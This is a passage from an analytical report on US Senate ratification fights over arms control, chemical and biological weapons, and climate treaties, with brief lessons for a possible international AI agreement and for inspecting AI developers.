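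| Increase over keeping the budget at its 2010 level | About $21–22 billion |
| Increase pledged in May, apparently to satisfy Kyl | $10 billion |
| Further increase offered in November | About $5 billion |

The first two rows come from adding up the yearly budgets in the White House's *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010). The 2010 budget was $6.4 billion, or $64 billion over ten years at the same level. Inflation would have forced some increase anyway, so the last two rows are a better guide to what the bargaining added. Even that $15 billion wasn't purely a concession, since Obama agreed that the complex needed repair. Winning the Senate's consent therefore probably cost between $5 billion and $15 billion over ten years, spent partly on things he wanted.

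The administration also planned to spend about $100 billion on new or improved submarines, missiles and bombers. The Senate's conditions required Obama to certify that he intended to modernise or replace all three, that missile defence would continue, and that he would seek talks with Russia on short-range nuclear weapons within a year. If Congress failed to fund the ten-year plan, the president had to report on whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest.

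Kyl voted against the treaty despite the extra money, but the money may have won over other senators. Bob Corker of Tennessee, one of the Republicans who came out in favour on 21 December, said he supported both the treaty and what the government had done "as a result of this treaty". We cannot know how many of the 13 Republicans who voted yes would have done so without the money. Some, such as Richard Lugar of Indiana, had supported the treaty for months.

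A president who promises the Senate future spending also needs approval from the House, which takes no part in the bargain. On 11 February 2011, six days after the treaty entered into force, the Republican chairman of the House committee that writes spending bills proposed cutting that year's request for the weapons complex by $312 million. House Republicans sought a cut of almost $600 million the following year, though later negotiations restored some of the money. Other Republicans then accused Obama of breaking his promise. Reif (2013), in *Fact Sheet*, argued that their own party was mainly responsible. He worked for a group that supported the treaty, but he acknowledged that the administration had delayed an expensive plutonium facility in New Mexico.

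The weapons complex eventually got far more money than Obama had promised. For 2027 the government requested $27.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. That is more than four times the 2010 budget without adjusting for inflation, though most of the growth came from later decisions and rising costs. Presidents Biden and Putin extended New START in 2021 without another Senate vote, because the treaty allowed one extension of up to five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

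### SALT II: a bargain that came too late

President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited long-range missiles and bombers more broadly than the first SALT agreements of 1972. Carter's fellow Democrats had a majority in the Senate, but many of them thought he was weak on defence, partly because he had cancelled a new bomber. In November 1978, an adviser had calculated that Carter would have to win over 20 of 24 undecided senators.

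Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, compared the SALT treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, who hoped to become president, came out against it in June. Another senator told a reporter that SALT was so complicated that "it hurts your head", and that busy senators looked for a colleague they could trust. Carter needed someone whose judgement on defence those senators trusted, and his best remaining hope was Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia.

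Nunn wanted higher defence spending in return for his support. He and two colleagues wanted it to grow by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter resisted in July, partly because senators on the left had warned him against an arms build-up. On 12 December, after arguing with Nunn for more than four months over one or two percentage points, he announced an increase of about 4%.

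During those months, a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba delayed the hearings, and Iranian revolutionaries took Americans hostage in Tehran. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December. On 3 January 1980, Carter asked the Senate only to delay its debate and repeated that ratification was in the national interest (White House, 1980), although many accounts say that he withdrew the treaty. The Senate never voted on it.

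The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in mid or late August. That may be too confident. The Foreign Relations Committee backed it by only 9 to 6 in November, and that 60% was less than the share needed in the full Senate. Still, delay clearly hurt the treaty, because it gave the Soviet Union time to do something that made ratification politically impossible. The United States still observed the treaty's limits until 1986, so the signed agreement had some effect even without the Senate's consent.

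### Why doves pay more

Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove could have gone to China, as the hawk Richard Nixon did, but would have had to give up more to win support at home. They call this difference the ratification premium. Politicians often go further and say that only a hawk like Nixon could have gone, because nobody suspected him of being soft on communism. The study combines a mathematical model of treaty votes with a comparison of four treaties.

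The model has three American players: the president, an expert senator, and the pivotal senator whose vote decides whether the treaty passes. The president and the expert know whether the other country will keep its promises, but the pivotal senator doesn't. Each player's satisfaction is

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of American resources spent on the military and f is the other country's share. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second part is the benefit of military strength relative to the adversary, and g measures how much a player values it. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

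For illustration, suppose each country spends 25% of its resources on its military and a treaty would cut both to 20%. Putting g at 1.44 for a hawkish president, 1 for the pivotal senator and 0.64 for a dovish president gives these scores, which are comparable only within each row:

| Player | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish president | 1.47 | 1.52 | 1.44 |
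| Pivotal senator | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| Dovish president | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

The pivotal senator wants the treaty only if the other country complies. The hawkish president has the same preference, so if he signs, the senator can infer that the other country will comply. The dovish president prefers cutting to 20% even if the other country cheats, so the senator learns nothing from his signature and has to ask someone else.

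That gives the expert senator bargaining power. If he is more hawkish than the pivotal senator, his endorsement is reassuring, but he may want something in return. In the model, his endorsement is still informative when the president has made concessions to get it, because he demands more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one. The pivotal senator can see the concessions, so moderate ones are a sign that the treaty is safe.

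The concession is usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. An expert who accepted an unrelated favour, such as a bridge in his home state, would find it hard to claim he had judged the treaty on its merits. A dove's treaty may therefore reduce total military effort by less than one would expect from its headline numbers.

The researchers compared two Democratic presidents, Carter and Obama, each with a Republican who had signed a similar treaty. Nixon's 1972 agreements with the Soviet Union passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. He promised the military a new submarine and a new bomber, but his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later said the administration had been determined to build both anyway. Carter and Obama had to offer more than they wanted to. Of all the major US arms treaties with Moscow since 1945, Republican presidents signed more and won larger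 majorities, but the share that the Senate approved didn't differ significantly between the parties.

The comparison of SORT with New START is the more persuasive of the two. Republicans questioned whether the inspections in Obama's treaty were strict enough, but none had voted against Bush's treaty, which had no inspections of its own and relied on an older treaty's. This suggests that some of them were judging the president more than the text. But Russia had invaded Georgia between the two votes, in 2008, and Soviet behaviour had also worried Americans more in 1979 than in 1972. Four treaties are too few to separate the effect of a president's reputation from the effect of Moscow's actions.

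The researchers also admit that they can't tell a principled hawk from a senator who only wants to deny the other party a success. In the model, both demand more in exchange for their votes. As the parties move further apart, these demands grow, and a Democratic president has more reason to avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement.

On this theory, a Republican president could win Senate support for an AI agreement with China with fewer concessions than a Democrat would need. But few companies or other interest groups lobby on arms control, as the researchers note, while many would lobby on AI. The usual concessions could also be self-defeating. A hawkish senator might ask for more spending on military AI, which could add to the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

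### How the test ban lost in two weeks

President Clinton signed the test ban in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it for nearly two years. He wanted Clinton to first submit the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and amendments to a missile defence treaty, both of which he hoped to defeat. As chairman, he could block the test ban by leaving it off the committee's schedule.

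| Date in 1999 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 July | All 45 Democratic senators ask for hearings |
| 22 September | Democratic leaders decide to press for a vote by 31 March 2000 |
| 29 September | Helms and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offer a vote on 7 October |
| 1 October | The two parties agree on a vote about a week later than that |
| 5 October | Party leaders begin discussing a delay |
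| 7 October | The directors of the weapons laboratories testify |
| 8 October | Debate opens, and Clinton asks for a delay |
| 12 October | Senators of both parties ask in writing for a delay |
| 13 October | The Senate rejects the treaty |

The Democrats had considered the risk that Lott would call a quick vote but thought it unlikely, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Lott had already asked Republican senators how they would vote and was fairly sure the treaty would lose. After demanding action for two years, the Democrats found it hard to refuse a vote. They turned down the first date but soon accepted another.

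The test ban treaty's supporters then had less than two weeks to find more than 20 Republican votes. Six former defence secretaries wrote to the Senate's leaders opposing the treaty. Former heads of the CIA and of the nuclear laboratories also came out against it, as did Lugar, a respected Republican supporter of arms control, according to WSWS (1999), a socialist news site. Supporters included the country's serving military chiefs and 32 Nobel Prize-winning physicists, but with such prominent opponents, a senator who was unsure could now vote against the treaty without looking extreme.

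The laboratory directors' testimony was particularly damaging to the treaty's chances. They said that American weapons were safe and reliable at the time and didn't need testing. They thought the government's programme for maintaining the weapons without tests had a good chance of success, but they wouldn't guarantee it. Both sides could quote this testimony, but it helped the opponents more, because the treaty had no end date and its supporters needed the votes of two thirds of the senators.

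By then Clinton knew he would lose. On 8 October he said the time "to craft the necessary safeguards to get the necessary votes" was "simply not there", according to International Information Programs' *Clinton Asks Senate To Delay Vote On Nuclear Test Ban* (1999). In arms control debates, "safeguards" often include promises of money for weapons programmes, like the one Obama later made. Clinton had about two weeks to negotiate such a promise, compared with Obama's eight months.

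John Warner, a Republican who opposed the treaty as written, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat who supported it, wrote a letter asking for a delay, and more than half the Senate signed it. But the two parties had set the schedule by unanimous consent, so a single objection could block a change made the same way. Helms and several other Republicans insisted on a vote so they could defeat the treaty, and Lott wouldn't overrule them. A last attempt to postpone the treaty until 2001, after the next presidential election, failed on the day of the vote.

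The Senate voted 48 in favour of the test ban treaty and 51 against. One Democrat, Robert Byrd, answered "present", according to the Congressional Record (1999). With 100 senators present, the treaty needed 67 votes and fell 19 short. Only four Republicans supported it. Even if Byrd had voted yes, more than a third of the opponents would have had to switch sides for it to pass.

The test ban treaty also failed to win a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule can't fully explain its defeat. The rule had more effect on New START, which had majority support from the start. Without the rule, Obama would have needed only two Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a Senate debate, and Kyl would have had much less bargaining power.

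The public supported the test ban far more than the Senate did. In a June 1999 poll that supporters often cited, 82% of Americans wanted the Senate to approve it. But few voters cared enough about such treaties to punish a senator for opposing one. In a December 2010 Pew poll, most Americans supported New START, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. A Republican senator who supported the test ban risked a fight with his own party, and most voters would at most mildly disagree if he opposed it.

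### Were the objections sound?

The main technical objection to the test ban was that nuclear warheads might become unreliable as they aged. The United States had tested them until 1992 to check that they still worked. The programme that replaced testing relied on inspecting warheads, renewing their parts, and simulating explosions on computers. In 1999 it was only a few years old and some of its largest machines hadn't been built yet, so senators were right to call it unproven.

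The programme has since done better than the opponents feared. The White House reported in 2010 that it had been more successful than expected, though officials who wanted money for the weapons complex had a reason to praise the programme. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had less at stake, concluded in 2012 that the country could keep its weapons safe and reliable without tests if it paid for the work. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion in more than 30 years.

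The treaty also gave the United States a way out if the programme failed. Like the NPT, it lets a member withdraw to protect its supreme interests, and Clinton had promised to consider withdrawing if the government could no longer vouch for an essential weapon. Opponents replied that no president would want to be the first to leave. That was a fair point about politics, but it meant they doubted future presidents' willingness to withdraw as well as the science.

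The second objection was that other countries could cheat. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, and very small ones are hard to detect, especially in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. In October 1999, The Washington Post reported that the CIA couldn't monitor small Russian tests precisely. The treaty's own network of sensors was then far from complete. It has since detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but a country with long experience could still learn something from explosions too small to detect.

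Supporters thought such tests would give a cheater little military advantage, since developing a new type of powerful weapon usually requires larger tests. They also pointed out that the treaty would allow on-site inspections. The United States can't demand these while the treaty isn't in force, so rejecting it made cheating harder to investigate.

Another weakness in the opponents' position was that many of them said after the vote that the United States should continue its own moratorium on testing, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). The moratorium carried the same risk to the reliability of US weapons that they had warned about, but it didn't bind any other country. It was easier to end than a treaty, which mattered to senators who expected the country to need tests again. For the others, concern about reliability was a reason to ask for stronger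 safeguards, but Lott's schedule left no time to write them.

### Forty-four states, nine missing

Even if the Senate had consented, the test ban would not be in force, because all 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it first. The negotiators named states that were on lists of countries with nuclear reactors and had formally joined the talks. Britain, China and Russia, among others, wanted to ensure that the ban would cover India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected strongly to being named and refused to sign, and the rule that was meant to bring it in allows it to prevent the ban from entering into force.

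| Position in 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but haven't ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then revoked | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The other 35 states on the list have ratified. Of the nine that have not, Pakistan is unlikely to move before India, and many analysts expect China to wait for the United States. American ratification might therefore bring in one or two others, but it would do little to persuade North Korea. The test ban was also harder to argue for in the Senate because approving it would have bound no other country until every state on the list had ratified. New START, by contrast, needed only Russia's ratification after the Senate approved it, and it was in force within seven weeks.

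Russia ratified the test ban treaty in 2000, less than a year after the US Senate rejected it. ICAN's *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty* reports that on 6 October 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Putin suggested revoking the ratification to "mirror the manner of the United States". He signed the law on 2 November. Russia gave up little by revoking, because the treaty wasn't in force. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia, as a signatory, must still respect the treaty's purpose. Putin said he wasn't ready to say whether Russia would test.

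His comparison was correct, since both countries have now signed the treaty and neither is bound by ratification. It was also convenient, because Russia could raise tension over Ukraine and blame the United States for the precedent. The Senate's vote didn't force Russia to do this, since Russia had stayed in the treaty for 23 years after that vote.

Countries have largely observed the test ban, even though the treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force. No country except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. The treaty's organisation in Vienna already runs its monitoring network, and CTBTO (2026) credits the network and the treaty with helping to create a strong international norm against testing.

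That norm is now under strain. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Inspectors can't settle the matter until the treaty is in force. Because the United States hasn't ratified the treaty, Trump wouldn't have to withdraw from it before ordering an underground test, though Congress would have to fund the test.

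## Chemical and biological weapons: industry for one inspection regime and against another

In April 1997, two and a half years before it rejected the test ban, the US Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and sends international inspectors into private factories. Jesse Helms, who already chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted this treaty to fail too. But the chemical companies that expected to be inspected had helped write the rules, and they lobbied senators to accept them.

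Drug and biotechnology companies opposed governments' attempt to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons. The United States rejected the proposed agreement in July 2001, and the ban still has no inspectors. The drug companies didn't oppose all inspections. PhRMA, the association of large American drug makers, had joined the chemical industry in asking the Senate to approve the chemical weapons treaty, which included inspections, according to the Congressional Record.

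### Chemical companies help write the rules

Many chemicals used to make medicines, pesticides and flame retardants can also be used to make weapons. The convention sorts the most worrying ones into three lists, called schedules. Companies report production above certain amounts, and inspectors visit some plants to check. Any member country can also demand a challenge inspection of a site it suspects, even if its owner has not declared it.

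At a hearing on 15 April 1997, Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on Helms's committee, estimated how many American sites and companies the rules would affect. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the hearing as *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

| Chemicals | Who has duties | Number in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and direct ingredients with little commercial use | Producers and users | 11 sites |
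| Schedule 2: direct ingredients with limited commercial uses | Producers and users, mostly above 1 ton | Fewer than 35 sites |
| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients with wide commercial uses | Producers, importers and exporters above 30 tons | About 100 sites |
| Other organic chemicals | Producers above 200 tons, or 30 tons for some types | Up to 1,800 companies |

Oil refineries, plastics makers and breweries had no duties. Most companies in the last row only had to fill in a three-page form once a year, stating where the plant was and roughly how much it made.

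Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, said at the hearing that his members had begun with many of the same worries as the treaty's critics. They had worked with American negotiators for nearly 20 years, and their top priority had been protecting business secrets. They had helped draft the rules on inspections and record-keeping, then tested them repeatedly in trial inspections.

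The rules protect secrets in two main ways. Before routine inspections begin, the government and the company can negotiate a facility agreement with the inspectors' organisation that sets out what inspectors may see at that plant. In a challenge inspection, managed access allows officials to keep inspectors away from something sensitive if the officials offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

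Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Houston company, feared that a visitor could copy his process just by seeing the production line's layout or operating temperature. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that officials would ask Johnson what he wanted to hide and write an agreement that kept inspectors away from it. The inspectors needed only enough evidence that the plant wasn't making a Schedule 1 chemical.

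### The cost of staying outside

The convention also bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals between members and non-members, starting three years after it entered into force. Mahley (2000), the State Department's negotiator on chemical and biological weapons, testified in *BWC Protocol* that the ban was partly meant to give countries an economic reason to join. American negotiators had insisted on this penalty under Presidents Reagan and Bush. If the Senate rejected the treaty, the penalty would fall on American companies.

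The convention was set to enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States, because enough other countries had ratified it. Members by then included Germany, Britain, France and Japan, all important chemical markets. American companies with plants in those countries would face inspections there even if the Senate rejected the treaty.

The industry usually estimated that staying out of the treaty could cost up to $600 million a year in sales. That was only about 1% of its $60 billion in annual exports, so the penalty probably doesn't explain two decades of cooperation by itself. Companies also wanted to show that they had nothing to do with chemical weapons. But the penalty still mattered in 1997, because without it a company could have helped defeat the treaty and avoided inspections at home without losing any sales.

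### The Senate fight of 1997

President Bush signed the convention in January 1993, a week before he left office, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate. A vote planned for September 1996 did not take place after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty. The following April, three former defence secretaries testified together against it before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

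Helms argued that the manufacturers' association spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, one of the former secretaries, who had said that big companies get along well with big government and that their ability to handle regulation keeps smaller competitors out. That suspicion is reasonable when large companies ask for rules, but in this case the thresholds spared most small firms, and Webber said a third of his members had sales below $100 million.

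Opponents also attacked the companies' motives. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, linked the association's support to the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such charges shameful and pointed out that his industry had long supported strict export controls. In Remillard's *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), another leader of the association said senators acted surprised that a chemical lobbyist was asking them to approve the treaty. His lobbying was useful because it is hard to defeat a treaty by calling it a burden on business when the main businesses concerned want it.

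Kathleen Bailey, a researcher at a government weapons laboratory, gave the most specific warning about spying. In a mock inspection of a rocket fuel plant, a team had collected samples outside the building and worked out classified details of the fuel and how the plant made it. Reinsch replied that the Defense Department had procedures to limit what the inspectors' equipment revealed. Bailey thought these procedures were useless against someone who secretly took a sample away.

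Senators and officials spent months negotiating 33 conditions, according to the Congressional Record, and agreed on 28 of them. One required the government to get a search warrant if a company refused an inspection. Another prohibited sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad, which partly answered Bailey's objection. But any other government could copy that rule and keep suspicious samples away from independent laboratories.

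The Senate removed the other five conditions. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* called them "killer" conditions because they would have prevented Clinton from ratifying the treaty. One would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify first.

Clinton also made concessions outside the text. He agreed to merge the government's arms control agency into the State Department, which Helms had long wanted, and promised the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that he would consider withdrawing from the treaty if it helped chemical weapons spread. Dole changed his mind the day before the vote. On 24 April the Senate consented by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats voted yes, so the treaty needed 22 Republicans and got 29.

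Industry support was only one reason the Senate approved the treaty. Republican presidents had negotiated and signed it, which made it easier for Republican senators to trust, and the approaching deadline stopped Helms from delaying it indefinitely. But the companies had removed an objection that might otherwise have led eight more Republicans to vote no, which would have been enough to defeat it.

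### Drug companies object to visits

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly built a huge programme, and Iraq had one too. In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would bind only the countries that ratified it.

Under the drafts' main provisions, countries would declare some of the sites that could make biological weapons. Inspectors would visit a few of the declared sites, either at random or to clear up a question about a declaration, and these visits would not imply an accusation. If a country suspected a violation, it could ask for a challenge investigation.

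PhRMA accepted declarations and challenge investigations but opposed the visits. *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, a statement of the association's position, listed its fears as the loss of business secrets, undeserved damage to companies' reputations, and costly regulation. Secrets are harder to protect in biotechnology because a company's most valuable asset may be a living organism. A 1999 bill in Congress noted that one strain of bacteria can account for much of a company's investment, and losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

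Companies also doubted that visits would catch anyone. According to Seachrist's report in the trade publication BioWorld, they argued that a weapons maker with advance notice could flush the equipment with bleach. They preferred challenge inspections, in which inspectors would arrive within hours of a decision that the evidence justified one.

A dispute in the summer of 1998 damaged relations between the companies and the Clinton administration. American negotiators proposed visits to clarify declarations, and told companies that this would help defeat other countries' demands for random visits. Three industry associations wrote to the White House on 24 July asking it to withdraw the proposal, partly because the text didn't rule out random visits. They heard nothing for six weeks, and then the negotiators put the proposal forward. An industry source told Seachrist it was "a major loss of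 trust in the administration", and said companies would now want to declare as little as possible, to avoid raising questions that could bring inspectors to their plants.

Some room for a bargain remained. In August 2000, members of PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the protocol, published a joint article. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, proposed five rules to make companies more willing to accept it:

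- The protocol and American law would define managed access clearly.
- Site managers, not government officials, would decide what inspectors could see.
- Companies would help prepare declarations about their own sites and approve them.
- Companies could comment on proposed inspectors before the government accepted them.
- The law would define confidential information as ordinary business contracts do.

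The two groups still disagreed about visits that weren't prompted by an accusation. The scientists thought the protocol needed them, and the industry didn't think they were worth the risk.

### A divided American government

The drug companies' objections reached the negotiations partly through the Commerce Department. Speaking for the department in *Testimony of The Honorable R. Roger Majak*, Majak complained that governments with little or no industry at stake kept pressing for rules like those on chemicals. The Defense Department wanted to protect its research on defences against germ weapons, by far the largest such programme among the negotiating countries. Elisa Harris, who coordinated the policy at the White House, had to find positions that both departments could accept.

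The United States therefore took a cautious position. Susan Koch of the Defense Department told Congress in September 2000 that it wanted to limit visits not prompted by an accusation to 20 per country and two per site over five years. She also called the protocol "an important and useful contribution" to stopping the spread of biological weapons.

 

In *The Biological Weapons Convention*, Koch accepted that the protocol wouldn't solve the problem but thought it would make it easier to see what other countries were doing.

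The government also never ran official trial visits at American drug plants. Donald Mahley, the negotiator, explained at a House hearing in July 2001 that the results would be useful only if they were shared with other companies, which competed with whichever firm had volunteered (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*). *The CWC and the BWC Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, a December 2000 editorial in a journal on chemical and biological weapons, regretted that government and industry had never worked as closely on the biological weapons protocol as on the chemical treaty, and that their discussions had often been superficial and sometimes polarised.

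### The rejection of July 2001

In the spring of 2001, the Hungarian chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text that he hoped governments could adopt by November. President George W. Bush, who had taken office in January, ordered a review of it. On 25 July, Mahley told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text and that "no modification" would let its methods achieve their aims (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called this a double rejection because Washington also refused to negotiate further on any such agreement.

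Mahley mainly argued that the chemical model doesn't work for biology. Factories that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are fairly few and easy to recognise, partly because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. An undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But thousands of American sites, perhaps tens of thousands, could do work relevant to biological weapons, and the list changes constantly. Edward Lacey, a State Department official, told the House hearing that a militarily useful chemical arsenal takes many tons of material, while a comparable biological one takes pounds, which a country could produce in a small room.

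Suppose a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 200 and received four visits a year, the average under the limit Koch described. Each declared site would have a 2% chance of a visit in a given year. A site picked at random from all 10,000 would have a 0.04% chance, and a weapons maker could avoid visits entirely by using an undeclared site. Most visits would also be to countries with large biotechnology industries, and Mahley considered those countries the least likely to be building such weapons.

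He thought the visits could still do harm. An inspector might learn a company's capacity or how it arranged its equipment, and a company that often used its right to hide things might look guilty. The Cato Institute's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* similarly argued that a cheating government would declare its weapons research confidential and keep inspectors out.

The protocol's supporters mostly agreed that visits would rarely catch a cheater. Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, argued that visits would still make cheating harder. A government that wants germ weapons would prefer to hide the work in an ordinary drug factory, where nobody questions the staff and equipment. If inspectors might visit that factory, the government would have to build a secret site instead, which is harder to supply and explain. MacEachin added that each attempt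 to hide work from inspectors would involve more people who might later talk. He made these arguments at a briefing for members of Congress, hosted by Henry Waxman, a Democrat. The briefing was published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

The supporters' case is persuasive for a country with a few legitimate plants, where a secret one would stand out. It is weaker for a small programme in a large country. Lacey was right that the protocol couldn't verify the ban, but verification was never its official aim. Earlier administrations had also thought verification impossible, as he acknowledged, and had negotiated for greater openness instead.

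### Why the allies didn't go ahead

The United States was almost alone in rejecting the text. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part had just supported it as a basis for a final agreement. The EU had already formally appealed to Washington to keep negotiating. But some of this support was probably less firm than it looked. The Acronym Institute reported that some diplomats suspected certain countries of endorsing the text to "score cheap points", knowing that the Americans were about to reject it. Several developing countries still wanted concessions on export controls that Western governments would have found hard to accept.

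European governments kept asking for a binding agreement but didn't draft one themselves. At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the delegates could only agree to suspend the meeting for a year. When they returned in 2002, they settled for annual discussions of matters such as national laws and laboratory security.

The talks worked by consensus, so the allies could have gone ahead without the United States only by leaving and starting again elsewhere. Other countries had done that in 1997 to ban landmines. A landmine ban still restrains the countries that join it, but a biological protocol without the United States would have left out the largest biotechnology industry and the largest defence programme. European companies would have had to accept visits that their American competitors avoided.

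They also had no equivalent of the chemical treaty's trade penalty. As Mahley explained in 2000, every country eligible to join the protocol already belonged to the 1972 convention, whose members promise not to hamper one another's economic or technological development. A ban on trade with members who stayed out of the protocol would have broken that promise. Dando and Whitby (2025) describe two decades of stalemate before the American position began to change in 2022.

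### Science, costs or a new president

The difficulty of verification made visits less useful and secrets harder to protect, which explains much of the American decision, but not all of it. Britain and Germany faced the same technical difficulties and had large drug industries, yet they wanted to continue. James Leonard, a former American ambassador who had helped negotiate the 1972 convention, pointed out that some of the companies were partly British and partly American, and thought the British side had fewer objections.

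Potential losses to companies explain more of industry's behaviour. Drug makers expected the protocol to put valuable secrets at risk, and they would have faced no penalty if the United States stayed out. They also had little to gain, since germ weapons were already illegal. PhRMA's support for the chemical treaty suggests that its members judged each agreement by what they stood to lose from it.

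Their fears may have been exaggerated. Koch reported that after more than 270 chemical visits and inspections at American military sites, her department knew of no leak of sensitive information. The December 2000 editorial said that American chemical plants had also reported favourably on their inspections. This is good evidence for managed access in chemical inspections, but it doesn't show how well managed access would protect a strain of bacteria.

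The effect of the companies' opposition on the government is uncertain. Leonard believed that the drug industry had fought a "rear-guard action" against the protocol and almost certainly mattered more than the military in its rejection. But he was guessing about an administration he didn't belong to, and he was speaking at a briefing hosted by Waxman, who opposed the rejection. The military also had its own reasons to oppose the protocol. To study the threat, American agencies had secretly copied a Soviet germ bomb and built a small germ plant from commercial equipment. Both projects became public in September 2001, and inspectors might have asked awkward questions about them.

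Mahley's testimony shows the effect of the new president most clearly, because he negotiated for both administrations. In September 2000 he was confident that the United States could protect its companies by the time a protocol took effect. Ten months later he said the protections were inadequate and no change to the text would help. The science hadn't changed, and Tóth's compromise included several American demands.

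A Democratic president would probably have kept negotiating, but the United States still might not have joined. The protocol would have needed 67 votes in a full Senate, including votes from many of the senators who had just defeated the test ban, and the drug companies opposed it. The election therefore explains why the talks collapsed in July 2001 better than it explains why the United States never accepted inspections.

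### What brought companies round

Chemical companies came to support inspections after testing them and changing the parts they disliked, while drug companies mostly reacted to proposals that officials had already written. CSIS (2004), a project by a Washington think tank, later did some of this work by bringing together American biopharmaceutical experts to consider inspections, and the chemical industry shared the lessons of its trials. By then there was no negotiation to influence. Governments that want AI developers' support would need to run trial inspections while the treaty text can still change, and find a way to share the results without revealing one company's methods to another.

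Chemical companies also knew roughly which plants inspectors would visit and what they would look for. An AI agreement could offer the same certainty if it covered large data centres, which are expensive, fairly few and hard to hide. That would be harder if inspectors had to examine the models. A trained model is a file of numbers that may have cost billions of dollars to produce, and anyone who copies the file has the product. In this respect, an AI developer is more like a drug company guarding a strain of bacteria than a chemical manufacturer.

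Chemical companies stood to lose sales if their own government stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI developers would face similar pressure if members of an agreement refused to sell chips to non-members or buy AI services from them. The threat would work only if the members included enough of the developers' customers or suppliers, and if no earlier trade commitment prevented members from carrying it out.

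## The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

American chemical companies lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they would lose sales if the United States stayed out. Coal, oil and car companies had reason to oppose a climate treaty, since it would restrict them if the United States joined and they would face no trade penalty if it didn't. In July 1997, three months after approving the chemical weapons treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 to warn President Clinton against the climate agreement he was negotiating.

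Governments first promised to limit global warming in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992. The convention set no binding limits on greenhouse gases, such as the carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil, and the US Senate consented to it without a recorded vote. Two later agreements were meant to achieve more. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only industrial countries accepted binding limits on their emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it.

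### Two conditions from the Senate

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, sponsored the July 1997 resolution with Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. In the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd–Hagel resolution, senators set two conditions for signing any new climate agreement:

- New limits for industrial countries had to come with "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same compliance period.
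- The agreement must not cause "serious harm to the economy of the United States".

The resolution had no legal force, but 34 senators are enough to defeat a treaty, and 95 had now stated their terms.

Hagel said the issue had united business, labour and farmers, according to the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, estimated that the treaty would cost 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs. In a February statement quoted by the labour historian Jeremy Brecher, its leaders had complained that exempting countries such as China and Mexico would encourage companies to move work there. The National Association of Manufacturers made the same argument about investment. Eighteen farm and food groups had written to Clinton about possible restrictions on diesel, fertiliser and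 livestock.

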